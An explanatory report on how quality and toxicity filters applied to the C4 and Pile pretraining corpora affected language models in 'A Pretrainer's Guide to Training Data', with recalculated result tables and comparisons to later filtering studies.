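# Quality and Toxicity Filtering in "A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data"

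## The study, its two filters and how their effects were measured

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge corpus. Most of that corpus comes from the web, and developers usually filter it first. A quality filter drops documents that a classifier finds unlike reference text such as Wikipedia and books. A toxicity filter drops documents that a classifier scores as likely to be profane, insulting, threatening or hateful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), tests how such choices affect the finished model by comparing models trained from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Quality filtering improved most question-answering results. Toxicity filtering made models produce less toxic text, but it also made them worse at recognising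 toxic text and at answering questions.

The preprint came out in May 2023. The conference version (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2024) followed in June 2024 at NAACL, the conference of the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper has eleven authors, from MIT, Cornell, Google Research, OpenAI and Carnegie Mellon, and an appendix to the preprint lists their contributions. Shayne Longpre of MIT led the project and did most of the coding. Gregory Yauney of Cornell led the evaluation and analysis of the two filters. David Mimno, also of Cornell, was a primary advisor who supported the analysis, framing and writing, particularly the discussion of takeaways and recommendations. Mimno therefore contributed to the paper's advice that pretraining should aim at models that recognise toxic text, but all eleven authors share that position.

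### Why developers filtered by habit

By 2023 almost every prominent language model had been pretrained on filtered data. Google's T5 used a list of banned words, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch, and OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA used quality classifiers. Developers sometimes disclosed which filter they had applied but rarely explained why they had chosen it or how it affected the model, a gap that Longpre and colleagues call "documentation debt". In a poster, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues add that laboratories kept repeating one another's experiments because nobody disclosed the results, and that each choice has wide effects because so many people reuse the same pretrained models. Testing a filter properly is also expensive, because it requires pretraining a second model without the filter.

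One earlier team, Du, Huang and colleagues (2021), did publish such a test in *GLaM*, a paper on a family of Google models. They trained a small member of the family twice. One run used 143 billion tokens of filtered web pages (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the other replaced them with unfiltered pages from a pool of about 7 trillion tokens. The model trained on filtered pages did better on both language understanding and text generation, with a larger gap on generation. The experiment compared one filter setting with none, so it could not show how the effect changes as a filter gets stricter.

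### The two corpora

The study used two public English corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 is cleaned text from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Pile combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, Wikipedia, biomedical papers, computer code, court filings and chat logs. After the team removed near-duplicate documents, C4 had 226 billion tokens and the Pile had 157 billion.

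The makers of both corpora had already applied rules to keep well-formed English, so even the "unfiltered" data had been filtered to some extent. The web portion of the Pile had also been through a quality classifier. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) reports a setting that kept about 24% of the original Common Crawl text. The toxicity filtering results come from both corpora, but the quality filtering results come only from C4. The original C4 also left out every page with a word from a banned list. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt it without that rule so that they could test the rule separately.

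### The quality filter

The quality filter is the proprietary classifier that Google built for GLaM and reused for PaLM. It is a bag-of-words linear classifier, which means that it uses the words in a document but ignores their order. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning any word into a number, assigns each word to a slot in a list. The classifier is trained on curated text (Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites) and ordinary web pages, and it learns a weight for each slot that helps to tell the two groups apart. To score a new document, it adds up the weights of the document's words and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In this study, 0 means high quality and 1 means low quality.

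In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3's published description to rebuild its quality filter, which is closely related to the one in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. They trained it to distinguish 240 million tokens of Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText pages from 240 million tokens of Common Crawl, and it classified held-out text correctly about 92% of the time. This shows that a classifier of this type can separate the two groups well, but not whether it can separate good writing from bad, because its training examples weren't labelled that way.

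Longpre and colleagues removed every document that scored above a threshold, T. (One figure caption in the preprint reverses this rule; the conference version has it right.) They tried T = 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7, which left 91%, 84%, 73% and 46% of C4. The study's results therefore describe a hard cut-off, whereas Google itself applied the classifier less strictly. Du and colleagues sampled web pages according to their scores, keeping some low-scoring pages to guard against systematic biases in the classifier.

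The team also tested an inverse quality filter, which removes documents that score *below* 0.5, the ones most like Wikipedia and books, and leaves 73% of C4. The ordinary filter at T = 0.9 leaves the same share, so the two models trained on equally large corpora that lack opposite ends of the quality scale.

### The toxicity filter

For toxicity, the team used the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google incubator. Jigsaw built it to help websites moderate comments, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to evaluate model output and reduce harmful training data, according to a Jigsaw engineering manager in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots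 nicer* (2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments from online forums that human annotators had marked for profanity, insults, threats or negativity about someone's identity. It gives a new text a score from 0 to 1 for the probability that a reader would find it toxic. A text that scores 0.9 is therefore expected to strike more readers as toxic than one that scores 0.6, but it is not necessarily worse. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) cites research in which the classifier wrongly flagged terms for identity groups and was more likely to mark African American English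 as toxic. The classifier was also trained on comments, while the study applied it to documents, which are generally longer and average about 2,600 characters in C4 and 6,200 in the Pile.

Like the quality filter, the toxicity filter removes documents that score above a threshold T. The thresholds were 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, close to the range of 0.3 to 0.9 that Perspective's documentation recommends. The filter left 98% of C4 at 0.95, 76% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.3. The inverse toxicity filter removes the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, those below 0.06, which raises the proportion of toxic text in the rest.

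The team compared these filters with the older method from the original C4, which deletes any document containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", regardless of context. This method removed 21% of C4 and 29% of the Pile, a similar share to the stricter Perspective thresholds.

### Toxic text and low-quality text

The two filters remove substantially different sets of documents, and the Pile's sources show why. The table gives each source's average score as a multiple of the average for the whole Pile. In this table, a higher quality figure means better predicted quality.

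| Source in the Pile | Predicted quality | Predicted toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Books | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Common Crawl | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Legal | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Social (chat logs, emails, subtitles) | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Academic papers | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Code and mathematics | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Books are the outlier in the Pile, scoring 3.5 times its average for toxicity and 1.9 times for quality, because they combine well-edited prose with strong language and erotic scenes. A strict toxicity filter will therefore tend to remove novels. Across both corpora, Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher predicted quality than mildly toxic ones, and that high- and low-quality documents differed little in toxicity. Books' high quality scores are partly a result of how the classifier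 was trained, since its examples of good text included books. The low quality scores for biomedical and academic papers are harder to defend, and Longpre and colleagues warn that such filters may remove useful specialised text.

### Training the models

The whole project covered 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. Besides the two filters, these models tested the age of the data and the effect of leaving out one source at a time. All were decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for text generators, which read from left to right and predict the next token. The settings table lists 88,064 training steps, with 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens at each step:

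$$88{,}064 \times 4{,}096 \times 512 \approx 185 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The table gives one step count for all the large models. If every model trained for that many steps, filtering reduced the amount of *distinct* text but not the amount of training. This is an inference, as the paper does not discuss repetition. The model trained on unfiltered C4 would then have used about four fifths of its 226 billion tokens, once each. The strictest quality filter left 103 billion tokens, so training would have made about 1.8 passes over them. The strictest toxicity filter left 137 billion, enough for about 1.35 passes. Milder filters would have caused no repetition. Quality filtering at T = 0.975, for example, left 205 billion tokens in C4, more than a model would have used in training.

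The experiments were too expensive to repeat much, and Longpre and colleagues describe them as "single shot". They said organisational constraints prevented them from releasing the models or the code, so outsiders can check the published tables for consistency but cannot retest the models.

### Measuring the effects

For question answering, the team first finetuned each model (trained it further on a smaller dataset for one task) on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then tested the model on 27 question-answering datasets, grouped by origin or type: Wikipedia, web, books, biomedical, academic, common sense, and "contrast sets", which contain existing questions altered by hand to make them harder. Each group's score is the model's average F1 relative to that of the model trained on unfiltered text. F1 measures how much the words in the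 model's answer overlap with those in the correct one. The books group has only one dataset, and several datasets count in more than one group, so gains on Wikipedia and web questions may partly come from the same datasets.

Toxicity identification is the ability to tell toxic from non-toxic text. The team finetuned each model separately on three labelled datasets and tested it on held-out examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes that a text implies, Toxigen covers subtle hostility towards minority groups, and DynaHate contains hate speech designed to be hard to detect. The study used the last two of DynaHate's four rounds as separate tests, so DynaHate accounts for two of the four scores in the average. Each score is an AUC-ROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one. On the scale used here, guessing gives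 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

The study measured toxic generation, or how often a model continues a prompt with toxic text, without finetuning the models. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt for a set of web text openings, some toxic and some not, from a dataset called RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the continuations, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. The result is the probability that a prompt yields a toxic continuation. This presumably means at least one of the 25, since the figure is so high (42% on harmless prompts for the model trained on unfiltered C4). A second set of prompts, used to test representational bias, mentions gender, race or religion. The models wrote 50 continuations per prompt, and the result is the average share that was toxic, about 4% for the same model. Because Perspective was also used to filter the training data, these tests show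 whether a model avoids text that Perspective scores as toxic, and any blind spot in the classifier affects both the training data and the test results.

The team then boiled the results down to one score for identification and one for generation. They print no formula, but their tables fit the mean of the percentage changes from the unfiltered baseline:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 100 \times \frac{m_i - b_i}{b_i}$$

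Here $m_i$ is the filtered model's result on test $i$, $b_i$ is the baseline's result, and $n$ is 4 for identification and 3 for generation. The calculation for the toxicity filter on C4 at T = 0.5 is as follows.

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | T = 0.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.8 | −1.5% |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 90.5 | −0.7% |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 86.9 | −2.4% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 81.9 | −2.7% |
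| **Identification score** | | | **−1.8** |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts | 84.6 | 65.2 | −22.9% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic prompts | 41.8 | 30.0 | −28.2% |
| Representational bias | 3.9 | 1.8 | −53.8% |
| **Generation score** | | | **−35.0** |

Both means match the published scores. The generation score of −35.0 averages the percentage changes in three different rates, so it does not mean that the model wrote 35% less toxic text. The smallest rate, on the bias prompts, contributes most to the average, with a fall of about two percentage points. Comparing this score with the identification score of −1.8 does not show that the filter did little harm and much good, because the two scores have different ranges. A model that never produced toxic text would score −100 for generation, but one that could only guess whether text was toxic would still score about −44 for identification.

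## Removing low-quality text

Quality filtering raised the average question-answering score at all four thresholds, and the mildest filter raised it most. The table gives the percentage change in F1 relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4. The figures come from the appendix to the conference version, except those for books, which appear only in the preprint.

| Filter | C4 kept | Average | Academic | Biomedical | Contrast sets | Common sense | Web | Wikipedia | Books |
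|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.975 | 91% | +2.7 | +6.4 | +6.1 | +6.1 | +4.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| T = 0.95 | 84% | +1.1 | −0.3 | +3.7 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −4.0 |
| T = 0.9 | 73% | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −3.5 |
| T = 0.7 | 46% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +4.2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −6.7 |
| Inverse | 73% | −3.3 | −2.7 | −2.2 | −6.4 | +1.2 | −4.5 | −5.0 | +2.1 |

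Even the strictest filter, which removed more than half of C4, left the model slightly better on average than no filter. The T = 0.9 filter and the inverse filter both leave 73% of the corpus, but the model gained 1.4% with the T = 0.9 filter and lost 3.3% with the inverse filter. The amount of text can't explain that gap, so the classifier seems to separate more useful pages from less useful ones.

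The preprint's averages are slightly lower (+2.5, +1.0, +1.2 and +0.7, with −3.1 for the inverse filter) because they include books. The differences are consistent with averaging over individual datasets and leaving out one that the preprint included. Wikipedia questions, which have eleven datasets, therefore count for much more in the average than contrast sets, which have three.

### Which questions gained

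At T = 0.975, performance on academic and biomedical questions was among the most improved. This puzzled Longpre and colleagues because the classifier gives academic and biomedical papers low quality scores, so a filter that tends to remove them should hurt performance on those questions. Books and Wikipedia get the highest quality scores, yet performance on Wikipedia questions improved little or not at all, and performance on books questions fell at every threshold. Longpre and colleagues concluded that a text type's measured quality does not predict which questions will benefit from the filter, and that developers should use more than one measure of quality.

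The low quality scores of research papers and the gains on academic and biomedical questions conflict less than they seem to, because the scores describe papers in the Pile, whereas the filter ran on C4's web pages, and many of the questions come from school science tests and textbooks. The academic and biomedical groups also share three datasets, so their gains overlap. The academic gain changes from +6.4% to −0.3% at the next threshold, although the two models trained on very similar corpora, of 205 and 190 billion tokens. The change is therefore more likely due to chance than to the text that scored between the two thresholds. The loss on books was measured on only one dataset, NarrativeQA, but it appears at all four thresholds and becomes a gain under the inverse filter.

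Longpre and colleagues trained each condition once, so their results don't directly measure chance variation, but their experiments on the Pile give a rough idea of it. Leaving out chat logs, emails and subtitles, about 1% of the corpus, lowered the score for web questions by 3.7% and raised the score for contrast sets by 3.5%, while the average changed by 0.3%. Leaving out Wikipedia, about 2% of the corpus, raised the contrast-set score by 7.2%, more than any quality filter did. Some of these shifts may be real effects, but a change of a few per cent in one group's score is weak evidence of an effect on its own.

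The averages are steadier, but still too noisy to show whether the smaller gains are real. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained models of 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens of filtered text, a similar scale to the study's. Changing only the random seed used to pick the classifier's training examples moved average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 points in French. The French models scored about 41%, so 0.8 points is a relative change of about 2%. Three of the four average gains in the table are smaller than that. The comparison is rough, because an average over eight French tests is probably noisier than one over more than twenty datasets. Even so, the ranking of the three stricter thresholds (+1.1, +1.4 and +0.9) probably isn't meaningful.

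### Recognising and producing toxic text

Stricter quality filtering also improved the models' toxicity identification, by up to 1.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the two DynaHate tests. On Social Bias Frames and Toxigen, no threshold changed the result by more than 0.4 points. The caption of the results table states that filtering *decreased* identification, but the table shows a rise at three of the four thresholds, and the paper's main text also reports a rise.

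Toxic generation also rose, by 7% to 11% on the study's combined score. It rose by 9.7% even under the inverse filter, which Longpre and colleagues called unexpected and took as a sign that a single scale of quality can't explain the behaviour. Alternatively, the one baseline model shared by all five comparisons may have happened to produce unusually little toxic text, which would make every filtered model look worse.

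The largest increase, +11.1% at T = 0.9, breaks down as follows:

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | T = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts | 84.1 | 85.2 | +1.3% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic prompts | 41.8 | 44.8 | +7.2% |
| Representational bias | 3.4 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 0.7 | +26.5% |

(The mean of these rounded figures is 11.7%, close to the published score.) About three quarters of the increase comes from the representational-bias test, where the rate rose by less than one percentage point. The two 95% confidence intervals overlap. That alone does not rule out a real difference, but if the two measurements are independent, the difference and its interval are

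$$0.9 \pm \sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.7^2} \approx 0.9 \pm 0.9$$

which only just reaches zero. Both models answered the same prompts, so a test that paired the answers might be sharper, but the paper does not report one. Nor can these intervals include the variation between training runs, since there was only one run of each model.

The baseline scores are uncertain. The paper's results tables for toxicity filtering and quality filtering give different values for what should be the same model, trained on unfiltered C4. Its Social Bias Frames score is 91.2 in the toxicity table and 93.1 in the quality table, and its bias rate is 3.9 in the first and 3.4 in the second. The paper does not explain these differences. Perspective changes over time, which might account for the difference in bias rate, but it is not used to score Social Bias Frames. The 1.9-point gap on that test is also many times larger than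 the effect of any quality threshold on it.

It is easy to check how much this matters by recalculating the scores with the baseline from the toxicity table:

| Filter | Identification, published | Identification, other baseline | Generation, published | Generation, other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.975 | −0.1 | −0.2 | +7.3 | +2.8 |
| T = 0.95 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +10.4 | +5.0 |
| T = 0.9 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +11.1 | +6.0 |
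| T = 0.7 | +1.8 | +1.6 | +9.6 | +3.9 |
| Inverse | −0.9 | −1.1 | +9.7 | +4.4 |

Identification hardly changes, because the differences between the two baselines nearly cancel out, leaving their mean results only about 0.1 point apart. The increase in toxic generation shrinks by roughly half or more. The result on non-toxic prompts is the most robust. The baseline scores 41.8 in both tables, and all five filtered models score between 44.0 and 46.0. Quality filtering may well have made toxic continuations of harmless prompts a little more common, but "+11%" is not a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

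### Similar text does not always help

The puzzle about academic questions rests on the assumption that a model does better on a task when its training data resembles the task. Yauney, Reif and Mimno, who also co-wrote the Pretrainer's Guide, tested this assumption later in 2023 in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They compared C4 and the Pile with common benchmarks, using several measures of similarity based on shared words, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and how well a model predicts the text.

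When Yauney and colleagues kept the task fixed and translated it out of English, the model did worse the further the text moved from the mostly English training data. But across the different tasks of BIG-bench Lite, a collection of reasoning and knowledge tests, none of 30 correlations between similarity and performance was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest, −0.67 between word-pair *dis*similarity and the score of one instruction-trained model, was in the expected direction. The measures of similarity also did not correlate significantly with one another. Yauney and colleagues say that they have not disproved the assumption, since all the benchmarks might already be similar enough to the training data. They filtered nothing, so their work can't explain why the quality filter helped. It does make the original puzzle less surprising, because nobody had good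 grounds to predict the gains from similarity.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* suggested building training sets that were deliberately more or less similar to particular tasks. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) later did something similar in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, ranking web documents by their similarity to training examples from ten benchmarks and keeping the top tenth. Models trained on this selection improved on nine of the ten tasks and needed less than half the computing power to match models trained on data from a strong general-purpose filter. Similarity to a task can therefore help a great deal when a developer selects for it directly, which a classifier built on Wikipedia and books does not do.

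### Why distance from ordinary web text matters

A quality classifier is not even designed to find the text most like its own reference set, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out. Let $p_{HQ}(x)$ be the probability of drawing document $x$ from the high-quality reference set and $p_{LQ}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the document the score

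$$s(x) = \frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x) + p_{LQ}(x)}$$

Here a high score means high quality, the reverse of the scale in *A Pretrainer's Guide*. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a document can score well by being common in the reference set or by being rare on the web.

Take two invented documents. Text like document A makes up 8 in every million documents of the reference set and also 8 in every million web pages. Text like document B makes up 2 in a million of the reference set but only 0.2 in a million web pages. Their scores are

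$$s(A) = \frac{8}{8+8} = 0.5 \qquad s(B) = \frac{2}{2+0.2} \approx 0.91$$

Document A is four times as typical of the reference set as document B, but B ranks higher. On the reversed scale used in *A Pretrainer's Guide*, A would score 0.5 and B would score 0.09.

By the same formula, if the study's classifier were ideal and balanced in this way, T = 0.975 would remove a document only if such text were more than 39 times as common on the web as in the reference set. The ratio would be 9 at T = 0.9 and 2.3 at T = 0.7. These are loose approximations because the real classifier represents each document as a bag of words, but they show why the mildest setting removes only text that looks nothing like edited prose.

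Nait Saada and colleagues tested the idea by training 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, using five different reference sets. Stricter selection generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference set. With every reference set except ARC-Easy, their predictions improved at first and then got worse as selection became stricter. With two reference sets, the strictest selection left the model worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

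"A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data" then sorted one reference set into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, models got steadily better at predicting text in the top band and much worse at predicting text in the bottom band, which most resembled ordinary web pages. In effect, stricter filtering trains the model towards the part of the reference set that is least like the web, which was also the part closest to the ARC-Easy questions.

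In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether filtered text could beat the reference set when both were plentiful. They took the top 20% of the web corpus as a large new reference set, trained a second classifier on it, and kept the top 1% of the web by that classifier's scores. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. This evidence is limited because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment compares strict with loose selection at least as much as filtered with curated text.

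This account fits the results in *A Pretrainer's Guide* fairly well. ARC-Easy belongs to both the academic and biomedical groups, and removing clutter could help with questions of that kind even if the filter kept no extra science text. But Longpre and colleagues did not report how well their models predicted Wikipedia or books, so the paper doesn't show whether the same thing happened there.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *DataComp-LM* that conventional reference text is a poor guide for choosing web text. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text chosen by simple word-based classifiers and scored them on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect result. The model scored 35.7 when the reference set was Wikipedia, 37.5 when it was a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and 41.0 when it was instructions and answers plus popular explanations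 from a Reddit forum. Adding curated sources such as Wikipedia and books to the training data itself raised the score of a smaller model trained on C4 from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered the score of one trained on well-filtered web text from 31.1 to 29.9.

### Style and quality

A classifier trained to distinguish reference text from web pages may learn only the reference text's style, or a feature as crude as its length. Nait Saada and colleagues found that when one of their reference sets consisted of short texts, the classifier rated short texts as higher quality.

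They also proposed a stricter test of whether a quality scale is meaningful. Training on clean text should sometimes teach a model to predict dirty text better than training on the dirty text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words, but not for the classifier's scale. When they divided documents into separate bands by score, training on text from the middle often worked better than training on text from the bottom 30% or the top 5%.

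In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, instructing it to keep the information the same. They then ran three widely used classifiers, which rate how educational a page is from 0 to 5, on both versions. The mean score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for one classifier, from 1.17 to 1.60 for another and from 1.18 to 1.59 for the third. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages failed a common cut-off of 3 in their original form but passed it after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

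Part of the problem is that the ratings used to train such classifiers come from a large language model. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose those pages from the ones whose scores had changed most, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. They also did not train language models on the rewritten text, so they did not show that letting it through does harm. Their classifiers are more complex than the one in *A Pretrainer's Guide*, which uses only a page's vocabulary and so has even less information beyond style and subject.

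### How much to remove

Li and colleagues found that stricter filtering worked better. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. *A Pretrainer's Guide*, by contrast, reports its best result with 91% kept. Both findings can be right, because Li and colleagues started with trillions of tokens and could discard most of them and still have enough for training. Keeping 10% of C4 would leave about 23 billion tokens, so training on 185 billion would mean repeating each one about eight times.

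The best setting also depends on the language and the classifier. Turki and colleagues improved French accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1% by keeping 15% of documents instead of 10%. The same change added only 0.4 points in Spanish, a difference that a change of seed could produce.

Larger models may need less filtering. From more than 500 training runs, Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that the best share of data to keep rises from the top 3% at $10^{20}$ operations of training compute to the top 30% at $10^{23}$. Their largest runs used about $10^{22}$, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers and found none distinguishable from noise.

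Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether filtering helps at all when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text. Large models even benefited somewhat from extra documents with shuffled words, presumably because related words still appeared together.

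They measured success mainly by how well the models predicted three cleaner corpora, including C4, which doesn't directly measure how well the models answer questions. From tests on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they predict that training on the raw text of a 240-trillion-token crawl could overtake training on one standard filtered version of it at about $10^{30}$ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, each large model in *A Pretrainer's Guide* used about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly 600 million times fewer.

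## Removing toxic text

Toxicity filtering made models trained on C4 produce less toxic text, and stricter filters had larger effects. It also made the models worse at recognising toxic text and, except at the mildest setting, worse at answering questions. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | C4 kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation | Question answering |
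|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| T = 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| T = 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.3 |
| T = 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.1 |
| T = 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Inverse | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.6 |

The Pile showed a weaker version of the same trade-off. At T = 0.3, which kept 60% of the Pile, identification fell by 2.7% and generation by 31.1%. Longpre and colleagues report no question-answering results for toxicity filters on the Pile.

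The question-answering figures above come from the appendix to the conference version because the summary table in the main text has an error. Its T = 0.5 row gives −3.5 for contrast sets and −2.7 for the average, but both numbers belong to T = 0.3. The correct values are −0.1 and −2.1. The preprint by Longpre and colleagues confirms this, giving −0.1 for contrast sets and −2.0 for an average that includes books. The error makes the moderate filter appear to do as much damage as the strictest one.

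Removing only the most toxic pages did little to reduce toxic generation. The T = 0.95 filter removed the most toxic 2% of C4 and left toxic generation unchanged, while the T = 0.9 filter removed 5% and reduced toxic generation by 9%. Most of the reduction came from removing text that scored between 0.3 and 0.9, which makes up about a third of C4. The classifier rates much of this text as only possibly toxic, so a developer who wants a large reduction has to discard many pages that most readers might not object to.

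### How large the identification loss is

The scores for the strictest filter break down as follows.

| Test | Unfiltered C4 | T = 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 | −2.0% |
| Toxigen | 91.1 | 90.2 | −1.0% |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 | −7.8% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | −10.2% |
| **Identification score** | | | **−5.2** |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic prompts | 84.6 | 55.0 | −35.0% |
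| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic prompts | 41.8 | 19.8 | −52.6% |
| Representational bias | 3.9 | 1.2 | −69.2% |
| **Generation score** | | | **−52.1** |

(The rounded generation figures average −52.3.) The two DynaHate rounds account for about 86% of the identification loss, and the average loss on the other two tests is only 1.5%. Filtering at T = 0.3 therefore mostly harms the model's ability to spot hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The adversarial writing can't fully explain the loss, because Longpre and colleagues also describe Toxigen as adversarial, and performance on it hardly changed.

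The DynaHate drop may also be partly due to chance. On the Pile, a filter that removed almost the same share of text lowered the two DynaHate scores by only 3.8% and 3.3%. Both DynaHate scores for a model presumably come from a single finetuning run, so one poor run could have lowered both.

The loss is small at moderate thresholds. Averaged over the four tests, the model trained on unfiltered C4 ranked a harmless text above a toxic one in about 11 of every 100 pairs. Filtering raised this to about 13 at T = 0.5 and 16 at T = 0.3. Across the same three models, the share of harmless prompts that led to a toxic continuation fell from 42% to 30% and then 20%.

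A loss of one or two per cent on any single test could easily be noise. The study has two sets of baseline scores, and on Social Bias Frames and DynaHate round 3 they differ by about as much as the T = 0.5 filter changes the results. The average identification score is steadier, and at T = 0.5 it would be −1.6 instead of −1.8 with the other baseline.

The order of the results is better evidence that the loss is real. On both corpora, identification got worse at every step from T = 0.95 to T = 0.3. If filtering had no effect and the five models differed only by chance, they would fall in that order once in $5! = 120$ times. The chance of it happening on both corpora would be

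$$\frac{1}{120} \times \frac{1}{120} = \frac{1}{14{,}400}$$

This comparison doesn't use the unfiltered model, so an unusually good baseline can't explain the result. It supports a real decline as the filter gets stricter, but its size at any one threshold remains uncertain.

### Removing the least toxic text

The inverse filter improved toxicity identification and question answering, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 41.8% to 49.6%. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers who need a model to handle toxic text should apply inverse filters. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) later took up the idea by adding toxic text to the training data.

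The recommendation is based on one model, and the filter changed the mix of text only slightly. Removing the least toxic 8% of C4 raises the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 from about 24% to 26%. The removed pages may have been of little use for training, in which case the extra toxic text explains less of the gains than it appears to.

Longpre and colleagues also state that the inverse filter gave the best identification on every dataset, which is true only among the models in the toxicity experiment. In the wider study, the model trained on quality-filtered text at T = 0.7 did slightly better on Social Bias Frames (93.3 against 93.2) and clearly better on DynaHate round 4 (86.6 against 85.7). It averaged 90.3 over the four tests, against 90.1 for the inverse filter. Increasing the share of toxic text is therefore not the only way to train a model that recognises it.

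### Banned words compared with a classifier

The banned-word list hurt toxicity identification about as much as the classifier did when they removed similar amounts of text. On C4, the list reduced toxic generation less than the classifier did.

| Corpus | Filter | Text removed | Identification | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Classifier, T = 0.7 | 14% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| C4 | Word list | 21% | −1.8 | −25.6 |
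| C4 | Classifier, T = 0.5 | 24% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| The Pile | Classifier, T = 0.5 | 19% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
| The Pile | Word list | 29% | −1.6 | −28.0 |
| The Pile | Classifier, T = 0.3 | 40% | −2.7 | −31.1 |

The classifier looks more efficient on C4, where at T = 0.7 it nearly matched the word list while removing a third less text. Its advantage is smaller on the Pile. There, the word list removed more text than the classifier at T = 0.5, but the resulting models had the same identification score and similar generation scores. On toxic prompts, the word list did better than the strictest classifier setting, with toxic continuations for 76.1% of prompts compared with 78.5%.

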